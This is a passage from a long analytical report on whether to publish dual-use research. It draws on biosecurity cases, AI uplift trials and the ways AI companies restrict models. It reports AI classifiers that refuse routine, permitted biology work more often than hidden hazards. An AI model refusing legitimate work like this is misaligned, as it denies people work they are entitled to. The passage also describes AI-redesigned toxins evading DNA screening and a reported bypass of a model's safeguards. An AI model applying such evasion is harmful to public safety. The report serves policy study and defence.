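By December 2014, NPR (2014) was reporting that an antitoxin already in the American national stockpile protected mice against the toxin. Other laboratories had found this out quickly once they could study the toxin, and critics asked why those laboratories had not received the sequence and the bacterial strain sooner. For about 14 months, the public record described a poison with no treatment. That could have interested an attacker, and most defenders could not check whether it was true.

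Arnon's caution would seem more justified if the antitoxin had failed. But he could have withheld the sequence from the public and still sent it to a few specialist laboratories early on, although, like the bird flu board, he had no established way to do that.

The horsepox paper was published with its methods. A group led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was thought to be extinct. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to bring back smallpox, while the researchers hoped that their work would lead to a better vaccine. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm) decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018. The press had reported the work by then, so a third rejection could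 have withheld the methods but not the news that recreating the virus was possible.

A journal may publish a paper even if the government asks it not to. In 2005 the US health department asked a leading journal not to print a study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply, and the journal printed it anyway. Few journals had a written policy to guide such decisions. Holtcamp cites a survey of 155 life-science journals in which only 7.7% had one for dual-use papers.

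In 2019 Gregory Lewis and colleagues examined the bird flu and botulinum cases in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argue that biosecurity rules are poorly suited to controlling information. A laboratory can lock up a vial and track who handles it, but it can't do the same with an idea. They advise researchers to think about hazards before doing the work, ask how much a result would help good and bad actors, and publish it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should decide when experts disagree, as they did in the bird flu case.

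### Warning about something nobody can build yet

In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, about the dangers of bacteria that nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread among people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders not support research with that goal.

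Redaction would have helped little here, because the main hazard is the idea itself. The scientists could warn people or keep quiet, but they couldn't explain why a line of research should stop without saying what was dangerous about it.

The argument for keeping quiet is that a public warning also reaches people who might misuse it. A hostile government that might never have considered mirror bacteria can now read that leading biologists think they could be catastrophic. Bostrom described this as an attention hazard, and it could last for decades.

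But biologists were the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium without meaning harm. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before changing course. A private letter to the few laboratories in the field might have stopped them, but it would not have reached a student who took up the subject five years later or a funder who had never heard of the problem. Publishing early also gave defenders a head start because nobody could build the bacterium straight away, whereas attackers have the head start when malware is already in use.

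A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, which accompanied the warning, gave another reason to publish. Biosecurity experts, the commenter said, keep so many of their fears private that outsiders can't tell how serious the risks are. The commenter thought it was healthier for everyone to have a specific example to discuss, such as mirror life, than to have "everything shrouded in secrecy", and that the example might also help people design rules for dangers that experts still won't describe.

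The warning started a discussion. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an American policy meeting with more than 125 participants, one of the first large meetings on the subject. Scientists involved in the warning say nobody at another 2025 conference argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (February 2026) was still asking what steps people were taking to prevent a catastrophe.

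Agreement was probably easier because few people had much to lose. Most biologists lose nothing today by giving up mirror bacteria, whereas a company that stops publishing threat reports loses publicity and its customers lose protection. It is also too early to say whether the warning worked. Even if no one ever makes mirror bacteria, that could be because they were too hard to make.

### Telling the screeners first

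Microsoft's study of DNA screening is closer to a report on a software flaw. Many companies that make custom DNA for researchers use software to check orders for the genes of known toxins and dangerous germs. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of redesigned versions, and their screening missed them.

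The study was done entirely on computers. The redesigned proteins were never made, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said this made the danger hard to judge, because researchers could not reasonably make the proteins to test whether they would work as weapons.

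According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, one of the first questions the team asked was "Who can we safely tell?" Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and copied the way computer emergency teams handle a zero-day.

| When | Who learned of the problem |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | The two DNA suppliers, a few trusted contacts, some US officials |
| The following months | Makers of screening software, who worked on fixes |
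| About July 2024 | The industry's consortium, which now has more than 40 members in ten countries |
| December 2024 | The public, in a first paper that left out many details |
| October 2025 | The public, in a fuller paper in *Science*, with the most sensitive data restricted |

Wittmann says that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested fixes on redesigned versions of 72 proteins to make sure that they worked on more than one toxin. The paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reports much better detection of the versions most likely to function.

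Better screening software protects people only where companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) said that most DNA screening was still voluntary and uneven. Somebody who wants to avoid screening can look for a supplier with weak checks, much as a criminal looks for unpatched servers. The difference is that one careless supplier can endanger people who have never dealt with it.

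The secret was also less secure than the orderly timetable suggests, because the AI tools were public and the team recognised that a person with the right skills could repeat the experiment within hours. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fixes, told Microsoft that shutting a door is useless once a person has come in, but that this is no reason to hold it open for everyone outside. Keeping quiet protected the public only from people who lacked those skills or hadn't thought of the idea.

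### Who gets the restricted data

Deciding what to publish took far longer than fixing the software. Wittmann says it took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some experts wanted to publish everything so that other people could build defences, while others wanted to share almost nothing. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence on the first paper, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. When the team submitted a later version to *Science*, the journal's reviewers asked for some of the missing details.

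The rule for combining opinions can matter as much as the opinions. When one objection is enough to remove a paragraph, the most cautious reviewer decides. If each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paragraph, it has about a 65% chance of being removed. The horsepox paper had the opposite problem, because it needed only one willing journal and so the least cautious journal decided. If each of three journals has a 30% chance of accepting a dangerous paper, the chance that at least one does is about 66%.

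For the *Science* paper, the team asked what each piece of data would add for an attacker who could already use the public AI tools. By that test, much of what the first paper had left out could go back in. The team put the rest into three tiers:

- **The redesigned sequences.** These might save an attacker some work.
- **The sequences together with the screening results.** These would help more, because they show which versions the software missed.
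- **The finished software.** An attacker would no longer have to assemble the tools.

IBBIS, not Microsoft, handles requests for the data. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass on the data. Alexanian says the committee looks for reasons to refuse applicants and, if it finds none, tries to give them access. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one, and those the committee refuses get a list of reasons and can reply.

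Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. IBBIS can release data once the risk has fallen, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. This arrangement is roughly what the NSABB asked for in 2012, when it wrote of a "critical need" for controlled access to sensitive research.

An agreement can't recover a leaked file, though, and a review takes time that researchers may not have in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, considers what would have happened if a similar proposal for tiered data had been in force in early 2020. Much of the early research on the virus might have been restricted just when laboratories around the world needed it. Checks can also favour scientists at famous institutions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter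 limits on access to riskier tools, but says security has to be balanced with fair access.

### What AI companies tell the public

AI companies also have to decide what to publish when they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, has proposed three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

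| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, who took part, the models tested, safe example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted experts, officials and other developers | Full descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and analysis, general ways of making the model more capable |
| The developer, the evaluator and sometimes government | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test questions |

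The categories depend partly on the results. A company would normally name the model it tested, for instance, but not if that would point readers to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. It could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Publishing reassuring results in full but withholding the details of alarming ones makes sense for each report, but it could mislead people who read many of them. Suppose ten companies run the same test. Seven get reassuring results and publish them in full, and three get alarming results and publish only a general risk level. Anyone who averages the detailed results will think models are safer than they are. Attackers may also learn to read a vague report as a sign that a company found something alarming. Companies could reduce both problems by committing to how much detail to publish before they see the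 results, with a short list of exceptions.

The forum's guidelines say that high-level findings, including the overall level of risk, should normally be public. They also mention experts who want more openness when a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous, since outsiders need to check that the test was hard enough. But the forum's members decide how much to reveal about their own products, and some of the reasons for secrecy are commercial. The Microsoft study at least gave an outside organisation control over access.

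### What could work for malware reports

Telling the makers of defensive tools first should work for malware too. Biologists borrowed this practice from computer security, where Microsoft's programme for sharing upcoming patches already does much the same. A company that has analysed a new backdoor could give antivirus makers a few days to write detection rules before it publishes. The attackers who wrote the backdoor already have it, so the delay would mainly hinder copycats.

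The question Microsoft's team asked about each piece of data is also easy to apply to threat reports. An author can ask what a paragraph would add for someone who already has the rest of the report, a copy of the malware and a good AI model. This is more useful than asking whether the paragraph sounds dangerous, and it may show that some redactions achieve nothing.

A system for requesting restricted data could help the "second-class tier of defenders" that McArdle worries about. A chemical manufacturer with no contacts at Anthropic could have applied for the indicators missing from Anthropic's 2025 report, and been told why if it was refused. Vendors could probably afford to check the requests. If a vendor published 100 reports a year and 200 organisations asked for the restricted part of each, spending 15 minutes on every request would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. Approving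 each organisation once would take much less time.

The harder part of restricting access is keeping the material secret. In the biology case, few people had access, and the project stayed confidential for about ten months. If 500 approved organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking a document, a leak would be almost certain. Restricted access therefore suits details that few defenders need, such as how a backdoor's code works, better than server addresses and file hashes, which many defenders need.

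DNA screening offers another approach for lists that an author can't publish. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences. The customer's order stays private, and nobody can read the list to learn what to make. A security company could similarly let others check their network logs against its private indicators. Attackers might use the service to find out whether investigators had discovered their servers, so the company would need to know who was searching and limit the number of searches.

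Reviewing work before it starts is less useful for threat reports. A funder can refuse to pay for a risky virus experiment, but someone writing a threat report cannot control whether criminals write the malware. Such a review could still help security researchers decide whether to build a new exploit.

The long deliberation is the part of biosecurity's approach least suited to malware reports. Microsoft's team could spend more than a year on its paper because the software makers already had fixes and an attacker would still have needed a laboratory, materials and skill. By contrast, exploit tools for the WordPress flaws appeared within hours of the patch. Even in biology, Diggans thinks somebody should repeat the screening study every six months because the AI tools improve so quickly. If each study took 18 months to clear for publication, three more would be due by the time the first one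 came out.

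## How much do models add to what is already published in biology?

Biosecurity researchers have run controlled trials to measure how much AI helps people. In a typical trial, they randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use a language model. Much of the scientific literature is online, so the difference in scores shows roughly how much a model adds to what is already published.

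Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use substitute tasks, such as answering exam questions, writing plans that experts grade, or doing harmless laboratory work.

### Plans and exam questions

Early trials found that models helped only a little, if at all. In a red-team exercise published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation, participants ranging from novices to experts played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Those with a model did about as well as those without, but they used public versions, which sometimes refused to help. The same year, OpenAI tested a less restricted GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy was higher with the model by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but both differences could have been due to chance.

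Better models made a clearer difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had both the internet and Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than those who had only the internet.

The best evidence on written and computer work comes from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single computer task. The models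 were from 2025.

The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models (one right answer for every 19 wrong) to just over 17% with them (one for every five). Novices with models were right more than three times as often, but still wrong about five times in six.

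On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The novices' lead over the experts is less impressive because novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had only 15 to 30. On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than novices using models.

### In the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that mimic the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Half had access to the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google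 and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with models and five without.

| Study | Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and computer work | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

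So few successes leave a lot of uncertainty. For the core tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. At the rates volunteers achieved, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

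Most of the other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without them, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with models reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

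Two smaller trials provide little further evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a common laboratory procedure. Within two attempts, four of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, as did three of the five without it. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which would hide some of the difference. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and saw no benefit from its model, but the tasks were basic and both groups did surprisingly well.

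### Why exam scores rose more than laboratory success

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A written answer can't show someone how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. At Los Alamos, an early version of the experiment used a ChatGPT model that could process video, and its instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

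But tacit knowledge explains only part of the gap. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that task takes careful hands and a trained eye. Another task, assembling pieces of DNA, included written work to choose the right pieces and materials, which the models often got wrong. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the models' mistakes rather than people's lack of skill, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

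How researchers score the tasks also matters, because an exam gives credit for each right answer, while progress on one step of a laboratory sequence is worth little if nearly everyone fails at another. Suppose 55% of people pass the first step and 10% of those pass the second, so that 5.5% finish. If a model raises the first pass rate to 69% and doesn't change the second, 6.9% finish. A trial with 153 people would almost certainly be too small to detect that difference.

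Novices also had trouble using the models well. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, even though a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them came to believe more strongly that a model would have helped.

### Newer models and more experienced users

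The laboratory result is for models that are now well over a year old. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In *Section 2* of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, Anthropic reports a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and those using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. This suggests that newer models help more with writing protocols, but it doesn't show whether the protocols would work.

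Some company trials are too small to support their conclusions. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection compared plans by a small group of novices who used either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The difference was not significant, and one participant's score was far from the rest. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because it doesn't show how novices would have done without either model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that some of those tests may have involved fewer than ten experts.

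Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner. A trained biologist may need help with only one or two things, while a novice needs more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 results weakly support this. By mid-2026, about eleven trials had compared people with and without a model on biological tasks, but none had tested trained biologists in a laboratory.

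A large gain in laboratory skill might raise the danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the pathogen, and the laboratory trial tested none of these.

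### What one more publication adds

In the trials that compare a model with the internet alone, both groups can read the same literature, so the trials measure how much a model adds to what is already published. An editor deciding whether to print a new paper needs to know how much that paper would add to a model, which these trials don't measure.

Zhang and colleagues gave people a long virology problem to solve with or without AI models, and gave both groups the published paper that described the underlying method. This was the only task set in the study on which models did not raise scores. People averaged 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. The researchers think the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, this one paper replaced much of the help that people would otherwise have got from a model. But the result can't show how many points the paper was worth,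 because only about 15 people took part, their instructions left out a required section, and no group worked without the paper.

Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, came closer to measuring the value of knowing what a publication contains. Before the technical report on mirror bacteria came out, he asked 12 biologists who didn't know about it to predict what would happen if someone released the bacteria. The ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged about 28 points out of 100, and the two who had only a web search averaged about 43. Esvelt, who co-wrote the report, then questioned the same model while trying not to give away the answers. The model's summary of that conversation scored 80.

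Knowing which doubts to raise apparently added about 50 points, which fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. Esvelt pushed the model to reconsider its claims, while the other biologists mostly accepted its first answers. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, scored only 5 even with his guidance, so the knowledge helped only with a model good enough to use it. The evidence is thin because one author tested one subject and may have given hints unintentionally. Sonnet also did the grading and could have favoured its own summary, and nobody was given the report itself.

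*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested models without human participants, found that small models trained without certain biology could still answer questions about it when given a passage containing the answer. The questions were meant to be easy with the passage, so the result shows that a model can use unfamiliar text but doesn't measure how much a real paper would help an attacker.

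In the other study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a published paper with its data tables removed, along with the software that the paper describes. Several models refused or were blocked. Most of the others could recreate the missing numbers they needed, though not every time. The redaction hid little because the software could produce the same tables. Extra biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help, since many failures came from small data-handling errors. Lee and colleagues did not give any agents the complete paper, so the test can't show how much the missing tables slowed the agents or reduced their success.

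### A trial with three versions of a report

A direct test would give everyone the same model and internet access, then randomly assign each person the full report, a redacted version or no report. Comparing the full report with no report would measure how much the report helps, and comparing it with the redacted version would measure how much the removed details help.

| Comparison | What it measures |
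|---|---|
| Full report minus no report | What publishing everything adds |
| Full report minus redacted report | What redaction prevents |
| Redacted report minus no report | What the redacted version still adds |

Suppose 60% succeed with the full report, 50% with the redacted one and 20% with none. Publishing everything adds 40 percentage points, and redaction prevents only 10 of them. An author who saw how little redaction achieves might either publish everything or withhold the whole report. The trial needs the redacted group to measure what redaction prevents, and the no-report group to measure how much the report helps at all.

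The report would have to be new to the model, and researchers would have to block it from the other groups' web searches. Its subject would also have to be harmless, since the trial gives strangers an unpublished text. The instructions need careful wording, because stating the goal may already reveal the report's main idea. An author should make the redactions before seeing any results. Repeating the trial with a weaker and a stronger model could show whether the details become more or less useful as models improve. A parallel trial with defenders would show how much the redaction hinders them.

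The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, a trial needs nearly 400 people in each of three groups, or more than 1,100 in total. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, says that trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so having the same volunteers try another model would have added little to the cost. Researchers could similarly save money on a three-version trial by testing each person on three unrelated reports, one shown in full, one redacted and one withheld. Exam-style tasks would suit this design better than eight weeks in a laboratory.

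None of the biology trials described here had all three groups. In software, Ullah and colleagues used a similar design, rerunning the same 15 flaws with different parts of the record removed, but they tested only a model. Wang and colleagues planned attacks with and without threat reports but had no redacted version of the reports.

Publishing the results would also need some care. If one paragraph doubled the success rate in a trial, identifying it publicly would show attackers what to look for.

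### Why malware is easier to test

Malware is text, so a model can write it, a computer can run it within seconds, and the model can use any error message to try again. In biology, somebody has to do an experiment before the model has a result to work from. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes GPT-5 improving a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, which suggests that models can make good use of results when skilled people supply them. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had to produce and interpret the results themselves.

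Laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to malware. The computer tasks are closer, and Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap on a programming task, where people scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. Even in that task, people did not have to break into a victim's network or get past a defender trying to stop the program.

The three-version trial would also be much cheaper for threat reports, because AI agents could replace most of the volunteers. Choi and colleagues spent about 35 cents per report to have a model prepare an attack for a test network. At that price, 400 attempts with each of three versions would cost about $420, plus staff and isolated machines. The attempts should cover many different reports, because results from a single report might not apply to others. A security company could run the trial on its own drafts before publication, when no model has been trained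 on them yet.

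## Is it better to restrict the report or the model?

An attacker who needs both a report and a model fails if either one is missing. Authors can leave dangerous details out of a report, and AI companies can limit what people do with a model. A company can train its model to refuse, block suspicious requests, ban accounts, give its strongest model only to people it has checked, or leave dangerous texts out of the training data.

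| | Restricting the report | Restricting the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Defenders lose the missing detail | People doing legitimate work get refusals or have to apply for access |
| **Reach** | One report, but against every model | Every report, but only on that company's models |
| **Durability** | Until someone else publishes the detail or works it out | Until attackers can get an equally good model without the restriction |

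Restricting the model has the advantage of covering reports that are already public. It is too late to redact the 85,000 WooYun cases, but a company can still try to stop its model from using them to help an attacker.

### Refusals, filters and bans

AI companies train their models to decline harmful requests. Many also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a proof of concept for React2Shell and links to the CVE entry and the React developers' advisory. The standard version of GPT-5.5 declines, though it may offer detection rules or a program that checks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 writes the exploit if OpenAI has vetted the user.

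An exploit had been public since December 2025, five months before OpenAI published the example, so a refusal would have protected few people. Refusals matter more in the first hours after disclosure, when nobody has released working code. But they also stop administrators OpenAI hasn't vetted from testing whether a fix works.

A classifier can't distinguish an administrator from an attacker if both make the same request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before.

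With such a margin, the rarer attackers are, the larger the share of blocked requests that come from legitimate users. Suppose that one in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those requests and 5% of all the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 from attackers and about 5,000 from legitimate users. That might be justified if it prevented a disaster, even though nearly all the blocked requests would be legitimate.

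Anthropic reduces the burden of its restrictions by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, and it has narrowed some of its filters. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

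Account bans come after the misuse, so they do more to stop a group that needs thousands of answers, as APT45 did, than one that got its code in an afternoon. Banned users can also open new accounts if the company doesn't check who they are. Bruce Schneier predicted in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) that AI companies' monitoring would become "increasingly irrelevant" as people ran powerful models on their own machines.

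### What refusals cost biologists

Biologists have measured this drawback more carefully than security researchers have. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task is to help design proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers might do. One fictional task is to explain how to produce a protein that is described only in an attached file and turns out to be a toxin. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent.

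Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the disguised hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model processed the biology. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks that the researchers gave to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%.

The combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to words such as "pathogen". Making this kind of filter stricter blocks more routine tasks along with more hazardous ones.

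The benchmark probably makes filters look worse than they are in ordinary use. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks full of alarming words and wrote the hazardous tasks without such words, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. A careless attacker might use the alarming words. The researchers also say the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that a company could reasonably refuse some of them. Most of the lead researchers work for LatchBio and American Wetware, two firms that would benefit from looser filters. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says that when he uses the best models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration."

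Letting models think about the biology might help. When the researchers asked agents only to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the disguised hazards, compared with 13% when they were given the task itself. The improvement is small, and it is based on few judgements because the filters had blocked so many requests.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is safe. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts, also measures how well each model's refusals separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. By that measure, a model that refused 62% of dangerous prompts and 74% of harmless ones would do worse than one that refused at random.

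Nobody has run a comparable test with threat reports, but the same problem seems likely. A defender who pastes in a whole report gives the filter a text full of words like "malware" and "exploit", while an attacker has good reason to make a request look ordinary.

### Who gets the less restricted model

Companies can avoid some wrongful refusals by finding out who their users are, and Anthropic began with a very small group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar abilities soon. So that organisations could find and fix flaws before then, it gave access and up to $100 million in free usage to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation,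 and to more than 40 other organisations.

OpenAI chose wider access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a tiered programme that gives users who pass stricter checks a model with fewer restrictions.

By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first partners had a head start, though flaws still need to be repaired after they are found.

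Schneier and David Lie objected early on, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that Anthropic had chosen too few defenders. Fifty companies, they wrote, "cannot substitute for the distributed expertise of the entire research community." Large software makers know much less about medical devices, industrial controls or a regional bank's systems than about browsers and operating systems. An attacker who knows those specialized systems could use a similar model to find flaws that the companies would miss. Schneier and Lie wanted funded access for academics and specialists, independent audits and published performance figures, including the model's false alarm rate. They also objected that a private company was deciding whose infrastructure to defend first.

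One reader replied that the essay ignored the danger of wider access, since professors might share the model with their students. Each added user does increase the risk of a leak, as each added reader does with an embargoed report. But a company can cut off a user who misuses a model it hosts, while no one can take back a restricted report once it has been copied.

Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. In June it released one model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and selected partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the November versions. The second change was an application process, described in the October rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

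| Level of access | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, detection rules, incident response, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Adversary emulation, authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, with a review involving the US government | None |

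This answers part of Schneier and Lie's objection, because an independent researcher can now apply with a paid account and a government identity document. The chemical manufacturer that could not get Anthropic's private indicators in 2025 could apply too. But adversary emulation, one of the defensive jobs that benefit most from a detailed threat report, is open only to organisations that can prove they do it. Anthropic still decides who qualifies and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

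AI companies also have commercial reasons to offer selective access. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets AI companies sell their most powerful models while keeping control of them. A security firm with access may find flaws that its competitors can't, so a safety decision about who gets access can also affect which firms win customers.

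Defenders can also lose access to a model suddenly, whereas they can keep a threat report they have saved. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality, so it shut out all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results that caused the alarm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries.

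Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary programming more often. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to be triggered than those on the less capable Opus 5.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls apply to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines. People can remove the safeguards on such models, and the developer can't recall a model after releasing it.

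Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag in general ability at 93 days on 3 December. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in computer security for GLM-5.3. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag in offensive security work at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

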